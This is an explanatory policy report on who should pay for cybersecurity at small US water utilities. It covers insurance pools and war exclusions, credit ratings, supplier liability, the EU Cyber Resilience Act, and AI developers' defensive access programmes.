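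A similar service in the United States would be affordable. At the Danish average of nearly $10,000 per member, covering all 49,500 community water systems would cost about $480 million a year, or $1.40 for each person they serve. The actual cost would probably be lower, because much of it would not grow with membership. A flat $10,000 fee would be unworkable for a village of 600, at more than $16 a person, so large systems would have to pay most of the cost, as they do in Denmark.

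Collecting the money would be the hard part in the United States. Denmark had associations that already billed utilities by volume and could add a charge after a vote. No American water association includes every small system or can compel a town to pay for monitoring. A state could instead add a charge per thousand gallons to the fees that utilities already pay their regulator, but legislators would have to vote for something much like a water tax.

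## Insurance for towns and small utilities

The head of Denmark's Tureby Alkestrup waterworks advised other utilities to buy insurance after hackers burst one of its pipes. A small American town can often buy it through a municipal risk pool, whose members share losses much as SektorCERT's members share analysts. Each town pays a premium into a common fund, which pays members' claims and buys reinsurance, or insurance for insurers, against an unusually bad year. Private water companies and pipeline firms mostly have to buy from commercial insurers.

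### How towns came to buy cyber cover

Older pool policies did not mention hackers, so it was unclear whether they would pay for an attack. According to *The Road to Cyber Underwriting and Independence* (Burns, Biever and Earles, 2022), a presentation by managers of three state pools, the Texas pool resolved this in 2016 by giving members basic cyber cover at no extra charge. It shared the risk with the insurer Beazley and did not examine each town's security. By 2022 more than 600 members had a standard level of cover, and about 27 had higher limits, which required a full application.

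Cyber insurance became more expensive and covered less around 2021. Route Fifty's *Cyber Insurance for Local Governments Costs More, Covers Less* (2021) reported a survey in which 69% of local governments were paying higher premiums. A Missouri pool that bought cover for 93 small and mid-sized towns saw the limit fall from $1 million to $250,000 each, while the deductible rose from $5,000 to $25,000. In Georgia, the insurer AIG offered to renew only if it could cut ransom cover from $250,000 to $25,000 per town without lowering the price. The Georgia pool stopped using AIG for its basic cover and began paying the first $500,000 of its members' cyber claims itself.

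| Pool | Year | Most it pays for a town's own costs | Deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 2021 | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Georgia | 2022 | $250,000, including any liability claims | $10,000 |
| Minnesota | 2026 | $250,000, or $500,000 for an extra premium | $1,000 |

In the same survey, 90% of local governments had cyber insurance, up from 78% in 2020. The Public Technology Institute, which works with local governments' technology staff, ran the survey, so it probably reached few villages without any. Nobody seems to have published the share of small utilities with cyber insurance, but it is probably well below 90%. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC told Bloomberg Law in 2024 that many water utilities still could not get cyber insurance.

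### The Minnesota pool

The League of Minnesota Cities Insurance Trust, the pool in the state that reported the most victims in July 2026, used to pay for members' own cyber losses out of their property premiums. The League's *2021-2022 Premium Rates* announced a separate charge for those losses, which helped the trust cut property rates by an average of 7%.

In 2022 the trust expected to collect about $1.7 million in cyber premiums. Minnesota has roughly 850 cities, so the average premium would be about $2,000 a year if every city belonged. The trust expected to spend $225,000 on ordinary claims (13 cents of each premium dollar), $500,000 on running costs, and $750,000 on reinsurance against a disaster (44 cents).

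According to the League of Minnesota Cities (2026), the cover now pays for investigators and lawyers, restoring data and networks, replacing computer hardware ruined by an attack, ransom where the law allows it, and net income lost while the network is down. Arkansas City's bill of nearly $164,000 for the 2024 attack on its water plant would have been within the $250,000 limit, and the city would have paid $1,000 of it if the trust had accepted every item. Members that need help outside business hours also get an hour of free advice from a breach specialist, which may be the most useful benefit for a town with nobody to ask.

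The cyber cover excludes injuries and most damage to physical property. The trust's separate property cover may pay for fire, explosion or water damage caused by a hacker, but a pump that burned out because an intruder ran it dry might not be covered by either. Hinton (2026) reports a large example of this gap in *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says*. In October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets and held the fridges at about 50°C. Brokers and insurers said cyber policies rarely pay for spoiled stock.

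A Minnesota city that wants the higher limit must answer yes to five questions about whether it trains all employees yearly, has policies on computer use, has a firewall between its network and the internet, updates Windows and antivirus software monthly, and makes monthly backups. These are sensible questions about office computers, but a town could truthfully answer yes to all of them while a contractor's modem, which bypasses the firewall, left its well controls open to strangers. The trust could also ask whether anyone can reach the controls from the internet, and check the answer with an outside scan.

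The League of Minnesota Cities has not changed its coverage limits since 2022, but it has raised the deductible from $250 to $1,000, according to its *2025-2026 coverage changes*. From 2027 the deductible will be $5,000 for members that do not train their employees every year. A town with a 10% chance of making a claim each year would save $400 a year on average by avoiding the extra $4,000. That might pay for an hour's training for a small staff, but not for much else.

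### The harm that premiums leave out

An insurer bases a premium on what it expects to pay. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the utility bears $400,000 of a $3.6 million loss, so even a perfectly priced policy would reflect only a ninth of the harm. Premiums for liability cover could reflect more of it if households and businesses could successfully sue for their losses, but Murphy and Stone noted that a company that suffers a breach is rarely liable for such losses.

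Suppose the premium falls by exactly as much as better security reduces the insurer's expected payments. The insured utility then has the same reason to spend as an uninsured one and still chooses $10,000, far short of the $50,000 that is best for everyone. If the premium is the same however careless the utility is, insurance makes matters worse. With $250,000 of cover, the utility bears only $150,000 of its loss, and the formula gives these results:

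| Yearly chance of a successful attack with no security | Utility's best spending, uninsured | Utility's best spending, insured at a flat premium | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | about $2,200 | $50,000 |
| 40% | $30,000 | about $14,500 | $110,000 |

Insurance is a better way to pay for recovery than for prevention, and the formula leaves out one benefit of recovery to other people. A town that can pay for investigators and new servers at once will probably restore the water sooner than one that must first find the money, and every household gains from that.

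Premiums are also slow to reflect a growing risk. In 2022 the Minnesota trust expected to pay out $225,000 for the whole pool, less than one claim at the full limit. Premiums based on years like that make the risk look tiny to a town board, and will until enough members have had expensive attacks to raise the average.

### Do insurers make utilities safer?

Insurers have a financial reason to prevent attacks on their customers, and some now scan customers' networks and tell them what to fix. In Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Insurers Step in to Fill Security Gap for US Water Systems* (2024), Sezaneh Seymour of the insurer Coalition said the company had reduced vulnerabilities at the water organizations it covered by more than 90% in six months.

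That is about as large as the fall in exposed water screens that Censys measured, but the evidence is much weaker. Censys published its starting number and method, while Seymour's figure came without the number of water organizations, the kind of weakness or any comparison with utilities that Coalition did not cover.

Another difficulty, according to David White of the risk management firm Axio, is that organisations looking for cover probably already care about security. In a made-up example, 40 of 100 utilities are well run and have a 5% yearly chance of a breach, while the other 60 are badly run and have a 20% chance. Thirty of the well-run utilities buy insurance, but only ten of the badly run ones do. The insured group will have a breach rate of 8.75% and the uninsured group 17.5%, so insurance will appear to halve the risk even if it has no effect.

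No academic study seems to have followed small utilities before and after they bought cover. Insurers have plenty of claims data. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of 69,683 claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among large companies, half the claims exceeded about $283,000. But claims data cover only organisations that made a claim, so by themselves they can't show which precautions worked. Insurers could find out by comparing customers that added a precaution between two renewals, such as a second login check, with similar customers that did not.

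Insurers would first need reliable information about their customers. In October 2021 the Georgia pool asked its members to complete security questionnaires, and only 20% replied. The pool planned to put compulsory questions in its 2023 renewal form, and considered charging weakly protected towns more or giving them lower limits. Both steps would encourage towns to improve their security if they could afford to. Towns that couldn't would pay more for less cover, and might leave the pool. Walker said that some water utilities lack the resources to meet insurers' minimum requirements, so those requirements affect them much as an unfunded mandate does.

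### Would a policy have paid in July 2026?

The Minnesota trust's guide lists "War or acts by a foreign state" among the main exclusions, without specifying how serious the act has to be. The guide is only a summary, and the full agreement governs any claim. But if the agreement has the same exclusion, the trust could refuse to pay for a member village's pump controller if it showed that Iran was responsible for the attack.

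Many commercial policies have longer exclusions. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required a clause on state-backed attacks in all its standalone cyber policies since March 2023. One common version, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), excludes losses from a war, from a state's cyber operation that is part of a war, and from a state's cyber operation that does major damage to a country's essential services or its defence.

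The July attacks did not come close to doing major damage to the United States as a country, but they could still be excluded if they were carried out as part of a war. That part of the clause has no minimum level of damage, so a few hours without a well would be enough. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) overlooks it and treats major damage to the country as the only test for state-linked attacks, and so concludes that most victims would be covered. That conclusion is reasonable for the case it discusses, in which Iranian hackers stole data from universities and companies in a campaign that ran until at least 2017.

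The clause defines war as armed conflict between states, declared or not, and the conflict between the United States and Iran plainly met that definition. Ten days before the attacks, American forces struck bridges and an airport in Iran, and Iran hit a power and desalination plant in Kuwait (Choukeir, 2026, *US, Iran Each Attack Infrastructure in Risky Escalation of Conflict*). An insurer would still have to prove that a state carried out, directed or controlled the attack, and that the attack was part of the war.

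The insurer would not need a formal accusation from the American government, because under the clause both sides consider any objectively reasonable evidence available, and official attribution is only one kind. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks as retaliation for strikes on Iranian infrastructure, though other accounts had found no claim by mid-August. Such a claim would help an insurer on both points. So would the opinion of Steph Barnes, an analyst at the cyber insurer Resilience, that the attacks were probably "tit for tat retaliation based on the kinetic conflict", as quoted in Snape (2026), *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*.

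The same CSIS commentary could help a town's lawyer. It suggests that Iran's leaders may not have ordered the attacks, which could have been the work of mid-ranking operators or of one faction trying to undermine another. Someone acting without orders may not be acting for the state. The town could also point out that President Trump had denied Iranian involvement. CSIS thinks he may have done so to protect negotiations with Iran. If so, a diplomatic decision would have improved a village's chance of an insurance payout.

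Some insurers use softer versions of the clause. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists several that do not apply the major-damage test when an attack affects only the insured organisation. That change would not help the towns, because the threat to their cover comes from the wartime part of the clause. No town appears to have publicly reported making a claim for the July attacks or having one refused. Many would have had little to claim, since restoring a controller's settings may cost less than the deductible.

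### What the Merck case settled

The best-known court case on such exclusions began with NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. The American and British governments blamed Russia for it. NotPetya damaged more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. They refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war".

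A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in January 2022, holding that a reasonable customer would take the policy's war exclusion to mean traditional warfare, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by Kennedys, a firm critical of the ruling, calls the distinction between physical and cyber warfare arbitrary. The insurers lost on appeal and then settled, which leaves some doubt about the precedent, according to IBM's *War exclusions and clauses*.

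The ruling helps a town only if its policy uses the older wording. Simmons & Simmons notes that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use exclusions close to one written before the Second World War, and a town with such a policy has a good argument. The argument that "war" cannot include hacking fails under the Lloyd's clause, which mentions hacking explicitly. Merck's dispute also concerned property insurance, and the newer cyber clauses are largely untested in court.

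The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank, proposed dropping war and terrorism exclusions for cyber claims altogether. It argued that applying them means establishing who attacked, with what state authority and for what military or political purpose, and that litigating this is slow and unpredictable. Under the Lloyd's clause, all of those questions still have to be settled for attacks in wartime. This is especially hard on a small town, which can't afford the lawsuit or wait long for a payout.

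### Prices and AI

Cheaper attacks give insurers reason to change their terms. If $1,000 of computing can turn a published fix into an attack, an insurer might refuse to cover losses from any flaw whose fix had been available for a few months. That would remove cover from the towns most likely to need it, those whose water departments are slow to install updates. The Minnesota trust's published list of main exclusions for 2026 contains no such rule and no exclusion for AI-related losses. The trust requires monthly updates only for its higher coverage limit.

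The trust's list of changes for 2026 does not mention AI either. The trust attributes the new structure of its cover to industry norms and gives no specific reason for the higher deductible. When the Texas pool set its 2026–27 rates, it named vehicle liability and property as the most volatile lines in the commercial market (TML Risk Pool, *Board of Trustees Adopts 2026–2027 Rates*). Both pools made these decisions before the July attacks, so their next renewals will be a better test. So far, there is no clear public evidence that AI has raised what a small town pays for cover.

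### A government backstop

Insurance works best when members have large losses at different times. If 30 Minnesota towns had each had a bill as large as Arkansas City's in July, the total would have been about $4.9 million, nearly 22 times the claims the trust expected in a year. Under the trust's 2022 terms, reinsurers paid only after it had paid $5 million, so it would have had to pay the whole amount. The trust also caps its payments for losses with a common cause at $10 million, a limit that 40 members claiming $250,000 each would reach.

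Under a backstop, the government would pay the part of a catastrophe's losses that insurers cannot. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, describes a September report in which the research institute of Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, said that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private insurers can cover. Reinsurers would benefit if the government took the worst losses, but the institute may still be right. No bill to create a cyber backstop appears to be before Congress.

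Attacks like July's are a poor example of the problem Swiss Re describes. If each of the 100 systems in CISA's count had cost $164,000 to repair, the total would have been $16.4 million, while the top 2.5% of large-company claims in the claims study each exceeded $22 million. Commercial insurers could easily have paid for every town. The war exclusion might stop them from paying, and a government backstop would help small utilities only if it required insurers to drop that exclusion.

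National taxpayers would then be paying for damage by a foreign government, but the money would still go to the utility, not to the people without water. Like free rescue, these payments would also weaken the utility's incentive to protect itself, unless the government attached conditions. Taking controllers off the open internet would be a reasonable one, provided someone helped the smallest towns to meet it.

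### Credit ratings

Risk can also raise the interest a town pays on its debt. Agencies such as Fitch and S&P rate the bonds that towns and utilities sell to pay for pipes and plants, and a lower rating usually means a higher interest rate. If a utility borrows $10 million and a lower rating adds a quarter of a percentage point, it pays $25,000 more a year. That is over half the price of the illustrative $40,000 security package, and unlike an insurance premium, it continues for the life of the bond.

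Like an insurance premium, a credit rating leaves out the harm an outage does to customers. It measures whether the utility will repay its lenders. They lose little from a week without water if the utility has savings or can raise its rates afterwards, however much the local hospital loses. Ratings can also discourage spending on security. S&P lowered its outlook for many utilities in 2025 partly because they were slow to recover rising costs from customers, and a board that buys security without raising rates makes that problem slightly worse.

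The smallest operators may not feel this pressure. A village that borrows from its state's revolving fund or a local bank may have no credit rating, and towns like it are also the least likely to have insurance.

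## Charging suppliers and AI developers

Insurers and lenders charge a utility for its risk and leave the utility to reduce it, but sometimes another company could reduce it for much less. A controller's manufacturer can change a factory setting once for all its customers, and an AI company can close an attacker's account before the attacker reaches any plant.

### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This party, called the least-cost avoider, need not have done anything wrong. Charging the least-cost avoider gives it a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the accidents the precaution would prevent.

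Suppose 4,000 towns each own a controller that ships with a well-known password. Each town could pay a contractor $200 to change it, for a total of $800,000. Or the maker could spend $50,000 rewriting the software so that the controller won't start until its owner picks a new password. The maker would probably add the $50,000 to its prices, so the towns would still pay, but only $12.50 each. Towns that would never have called a contractor would be protected too.

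Which party can take a precaution at the lowest cost depends on the precaution. The equipment maker can most cheaply secure the factory settings, and the installer can most cheaply secure the connection between a modem and a pump. Only the utility can cheaply cancel a former employee's login.

The party that could prevent an attack at the lowest cost may be unable to pay for the damage. A contractor with five employees could have left a dozen towns' pumps open to attack, and in the Gordon–Loeb example one successful attack costs everyone $3.6 million in total. Paying for one such attack would bankrupt the firm, so it could not cover attacks on all twelve towns. Towns could require their installers to carry insurance, but a village that hires the only contractor in the county has little power to insist.

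### What makers and installers left to the towns

The controllers that hackers reached in 2023, including the one at Aliquippa, shipped with the password 1111, according to *America’s Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. The hackers searched the internet for that model and tried the password on the ones they found, including those at a brewery and an aquatics centre. Within weeks, the maker, Unitronics, released software that required owners to replace the password. It could have done so years earlier, and the delay cost Unitronics little because its customers bore the risk.

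The case against Rockwell over the July 2026 attacks is less clear. In its notice about the attacks on MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers, the FBI (2026) told utilities to replace or isolate end-of-life equipment, and to set firm dates for retiring anything they could not replace at once. That suggests Rockwell no longer supported some of the controllers, but it doesn't show which ones, or whether Rockwell still issued fixes for both models.

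Support might not have made much difference, because the intruders changed an address and switched on a password, which are both ordinary functions of the controller. Rockwell can reasonably say that it built these controllers for closed networks and that somebody else put them online. Calabresi's test therefore points to the installer, who can set a cellular modem to accept connections only from the town's own computer at almost no cost when fitting it. Doing it later takes another trip to every pump, and by then people may have forgotten that the modem is there.

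Rules for manufacturers would still cover a lot of equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation counted 713 federal advisories about industrial-control flaws affecting the water sector between 2010 and July 2026, and more than half concerned products from Siemens, Rockwell, Schneider Electric or ABB. Advisories are only a rough guide to market share, since a company that looks harder for flaws publishes more of them.

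### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has put much of this argument into law for new products. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers. Makers must sell products with secure settings by default and without known flaws that attackers could exploit. They must fix flaws for as long as they expect customers to use the product. This period is normally at least five years and should be longer for industrial equipment. Security updates must generally be free. Regulators can fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

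The duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The reporting duty covers products already sold. The other duties apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after the 2027 date, so a controller a waterworks bought in 2015 can stay as it is. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, only about a quarter will have been replaced between that date and the end of 2032. The Act also exempts spare parts identical to the ones they replace.

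The Act also leaves owners to do the work of installing updates. Makers should generally offer automatic updates, but the Act makes allowance for industrial settings, where an unexpected update could interrupt a plant. A rule requiring free updates would not have helped the Danish energy companies that declined Zyxel's firewall update in 2023, because the charge was for installing it.

American towns may benefit from European security requirements. Siemens, Schneider and Rockwell all sell in Europe, and it would be expensive to maintain a secure version of a controller for Europe and a weaker one for everyone else. Towns would benefit only as they buy new equipment.

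### The American preference for promises

The United States mostly relies on voluntary commitments from makers. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, which commits them to work toward goals such as fewer default passwords and wider use of multifactor authentication. The pledge covers business software but not physical products, so a company could meet it in full and still ship controllers with the default password 1111.

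CISA also published a guide in January 2025 that encourages owners of operational technology to demand more from suppliers. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing* similarly advises power companies to ask suppliers whether they scan their products with AI and how quickly they issue fixes. A large company can switch suppliers if it dislikes the answers, but a village that buys one controller every few years, through a contractor who stocks one brand, can't. A buyers' group might do better, because suppliers would want to keep a customer that represented APPA's nearly 2,000 utilities.

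Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology testified to the House in May about research on how misaligned incentives in the technology industry leave infrastructure exposed, using water as his example. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had proposed addressing the problem directly by making software makers liable for insecure products, but Congress has not passed a law to do so.

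### What AI developers have offered

AI developers have so far contributed mainly access to their own models. Anthropic announced the best-known programme on 7 April (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The 12 launch members, including Anthropic, were mostly technology companies, with one bank and no utility. More than 40 other organisations got access.

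Makers of industrial equipment were annoyed at being left out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with power and water among the sectors, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* pointed out that Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders cannot count the utilities. Anthropic said that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, whereas America's small community water systems together supply about 24 million. Many of the new members are suppliers. Choosing organisations by their reach is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people per scan, but it means that a village water department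 could hardly have qualified.

Anthropic's programme for state and local governments, also launched in June, is closer to the scale of a small town. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 in credits out of a total of $15 million. That is far more computing than a village could use. AISI's search of its own research platform cost under £1,000 in total, and $15 million would pay for more than 10,000 such searches. A village lacks somebody to point the model at the right system and act on the results.

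OpenAI made a much larger pledge on 3 September, committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it aims for organisations to use within six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water and electricity operators are among those with priority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI also said that the utilities at its second gathering together served more than half of the American population. Since fewer than a tenth of water systems supply 84% of customers, that could have been true even if no small utilities attended.

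Google joined Glasswing as a launch partner. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs software, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. The company's charitable arm has separately committed more than $25 million to university clinics, where students give local organisations free security help.

| Programme | What the company committed | Published reach | Small water, power or pipeline operators helped |
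|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | About 200 organisations | No count published |
| Anthropic, state and local governments | Up to $15 million in credits | More than half of the states | No count published |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in subsidised access and support | 2,000 approved organisations across all of Daybreak | No count published |
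| Google, university clinics | More than $25 million | Clinics at universities around the country | No count published |

After the July attacks, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. The company says teams used the support to check code and settings, then develop and confirm fixes, while their water systems kept running. It did not say how many teams took part or whether any came from a town the size of Braham.

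### Help that arrives through a supplier

A small utility may gain most from a programme that helps its suppliers, even if it never joins one itself. If Rockwell uses a strong model to find a flaw in a controller and issues a fix, every owner of that controller can install it. In October, Anthropic started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program with 11 partners, including Rockwell, Hitachi, Dragos and several consultancies. The programme will supply models, engineers and threat research to companies that already look after industrial equipment. This is a better way to reach a village utility than asking it to apply, because it already buys the equipment.

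Anthropic also plans to put its models inside security products. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), users would receive a suggested patch or an alert but could not instruct the model directly, which makes misuse harder. Dragos, one of the 11 partners, gives small utilities its monitoring platform free. If a model behind that platform sorted the alerts, a two-person department might have one clear instruction to follow instead of a screen it has no time to read, though this is not a reported result.

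Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic had not specified who would pay for the computing or how partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. Testing is the harder problem, because two towns may run different software versions on the same model of controller and connect it to different pumps. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, some water operators refuse even important security updates because they can't keep the plant offline long enough.

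Finding flaws faster makes more work for small operators' staff, who already have too much. In April, WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) warned members to expect more frequent and more urgent patches. Suppose a town has 20 networked devices, each needs one fix a year, and each fix takes four hours to test and install, for a total of 80 hours. If AI raises the number to six fixes per device, the town needs 480 hours a year, or about a quarter of one employee's working time. The town will skip most of the fixes, and attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw the town left open.

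Leaving the flaws unfound would be little better, because attackers using open models would probably find many of them some months later, before anyone had a fix. A town can avoid much of the work by taking its controllers off the open internet, since a flaw is far less urgent in a device that strangers can't reach. Manufacturers could help by stating which fixes matter for equipment already isolated.

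Anthropic has conceded much of this. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes the company's view that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

### Should developers have to pay?

All of these offers are voluntary, and the companies can end them. On 27 August, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, published a letter urging AI developers to give infrastructure operators access to models and help in using them (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*). The letter did not ask for a law requiring this. Free tools also serve a developer's commercial interests, because a utility that builds its defences around one company's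 model may have to pay to keep using it. Verified government bodies can already buy OpenAI's standard defensive access at half price, but they still have to pay the other half.

Liability would give developers a stronger reason to prevent misuse. A developer is plausibly the least-cost avoider of an attack run through its own service, since one company can watch for misuse on behalf of every plant. But it would be hard to prove which attacks its model caused. In the Gordon–Loeb example, AI raises an undefended utility's yearly chance of a successful attack from 10% to 40%. Three of every four successful attacks would not have happened without AI, but nobody could tell which three. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Each attack would have a 75% chance of being due to AI, so developers would pay for all four, including the one that would have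 happened anyway. If AI raised the chance only to 15%, developers would pay for none, despite having caused a third of the attacks.

When victims cannot show whose product harmed them, courts have occasionally divided damages among the manufacturers. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken in pregnancy, recover from its makers according to market share. Under the same approach, an AI developer with strong safeguards would owe as much as a careless one with the same market share.

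Liability would also fall hardest on the companies that are easiest to trace. The files from Monterrey identified Claude and GPT, and Anthropic and OpenAI could check their records. An intruder who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no company account records, and the model's developer may be in China, where a town could not practically sue. If liability led companies to restrict closed models while open ones stayed unrestricted, attackers would switch to open ones. Open models lag by several months, so this would still delay attackers for a while, but it would not make the plant safer after that.

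In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the attorney general sue developers of the largest AI models for breaking its safety rules. The harms it aimed to prevent included cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The July attacks would have been far below that threshold, so a law of this kind would protect a village only against disasters that also harm many other places.

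The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Individuals can claim compensation when a defect, including a missing security update, injures them or damages their private property. Utilities cannot claim, and a household that only went without water for a day would have little to claim for.

A levy avoids having to prove who caused the damage. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress authorised spending from a fund that can pay for clean-up when the polluter is unknown or won't pay. The fund is financed largely by a tax on each barrel of oil. A charge on AI companies' revenue could similarly pay for defence, but before an attack. If OpenAI's $1 billion were cash, it would pay for 180 travelling advisers for small water systems for 37 years, at about $27 million a year.

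Unlike liability, a flat levy has the weakness that a developer pays the same whether or not its safeguards work. Regulators could charge less for models whose safeguards hold up in testing, though developers would then argue about the tests. Regulators would also have trouble collecting from the makers of downloadable models, who may earn nothing from American users. No bill before Congress appears to propose such a levy, and Senator Schiff's would rely on federal taxpayers instead. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky wrote that such efforts are well intentioned but do not address the underlying causes.

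The best objection to charging developers is that many weaknesses at small operators are older than the AI models. The July attacks hardly needed AI, and where a controller accepts commands from anyone, its maker or installer could prevent attacks at the lowest cost. The objection is weaker against a levy that covers only the risk AI adds, since AI makes old weaknesses easier to exploit, as the federal agencies warned in August. But calculating that added risk raises the same problem of tracing causes, so a levy would have to rest on a rough political judgement about what developers owe.

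### Whether any of it has helped a small operator

No published measurement shows that a developer's programme has made a small water, power or pipeline operator harder to attack. Anthropic's partners count flaws found, and OpenAI counts approved organisations. The free scanner for open-source software that Anthropic launched in October sends its reports to maintainers without human review. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic caps its liability for the service at $1,000. The cap is understandable for a free service, but it leaves whoever acts on a mistaken report to cover any loss above that amount.

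The better evidence about small utilities comes from the work of human advisers rather than AI models. The Department of Agriculture finished a year-long pilot in 2025 in which travelling advisers carried out 24 full assessments and had nearly 300 direct contacts with rural utilities. FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) reports that utilities were most willing to take part when the help came in person and in plain language. A newer pilot in Texas, Project Watershed 250, began on 31 August and offers utilities six months of free services from government and companies, including the AI developer Reflection AI.

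That pilot and OpenAI's six-month target both end around the start of March 2027, which would be a natural time to publish results. Texas could report whether exposed controllers became rarer at the participating utilities than at similar ones outside the pilot. OpenAI could report how much of the $1 billion went to systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, and how many flaws those systems' operators found and fixed.
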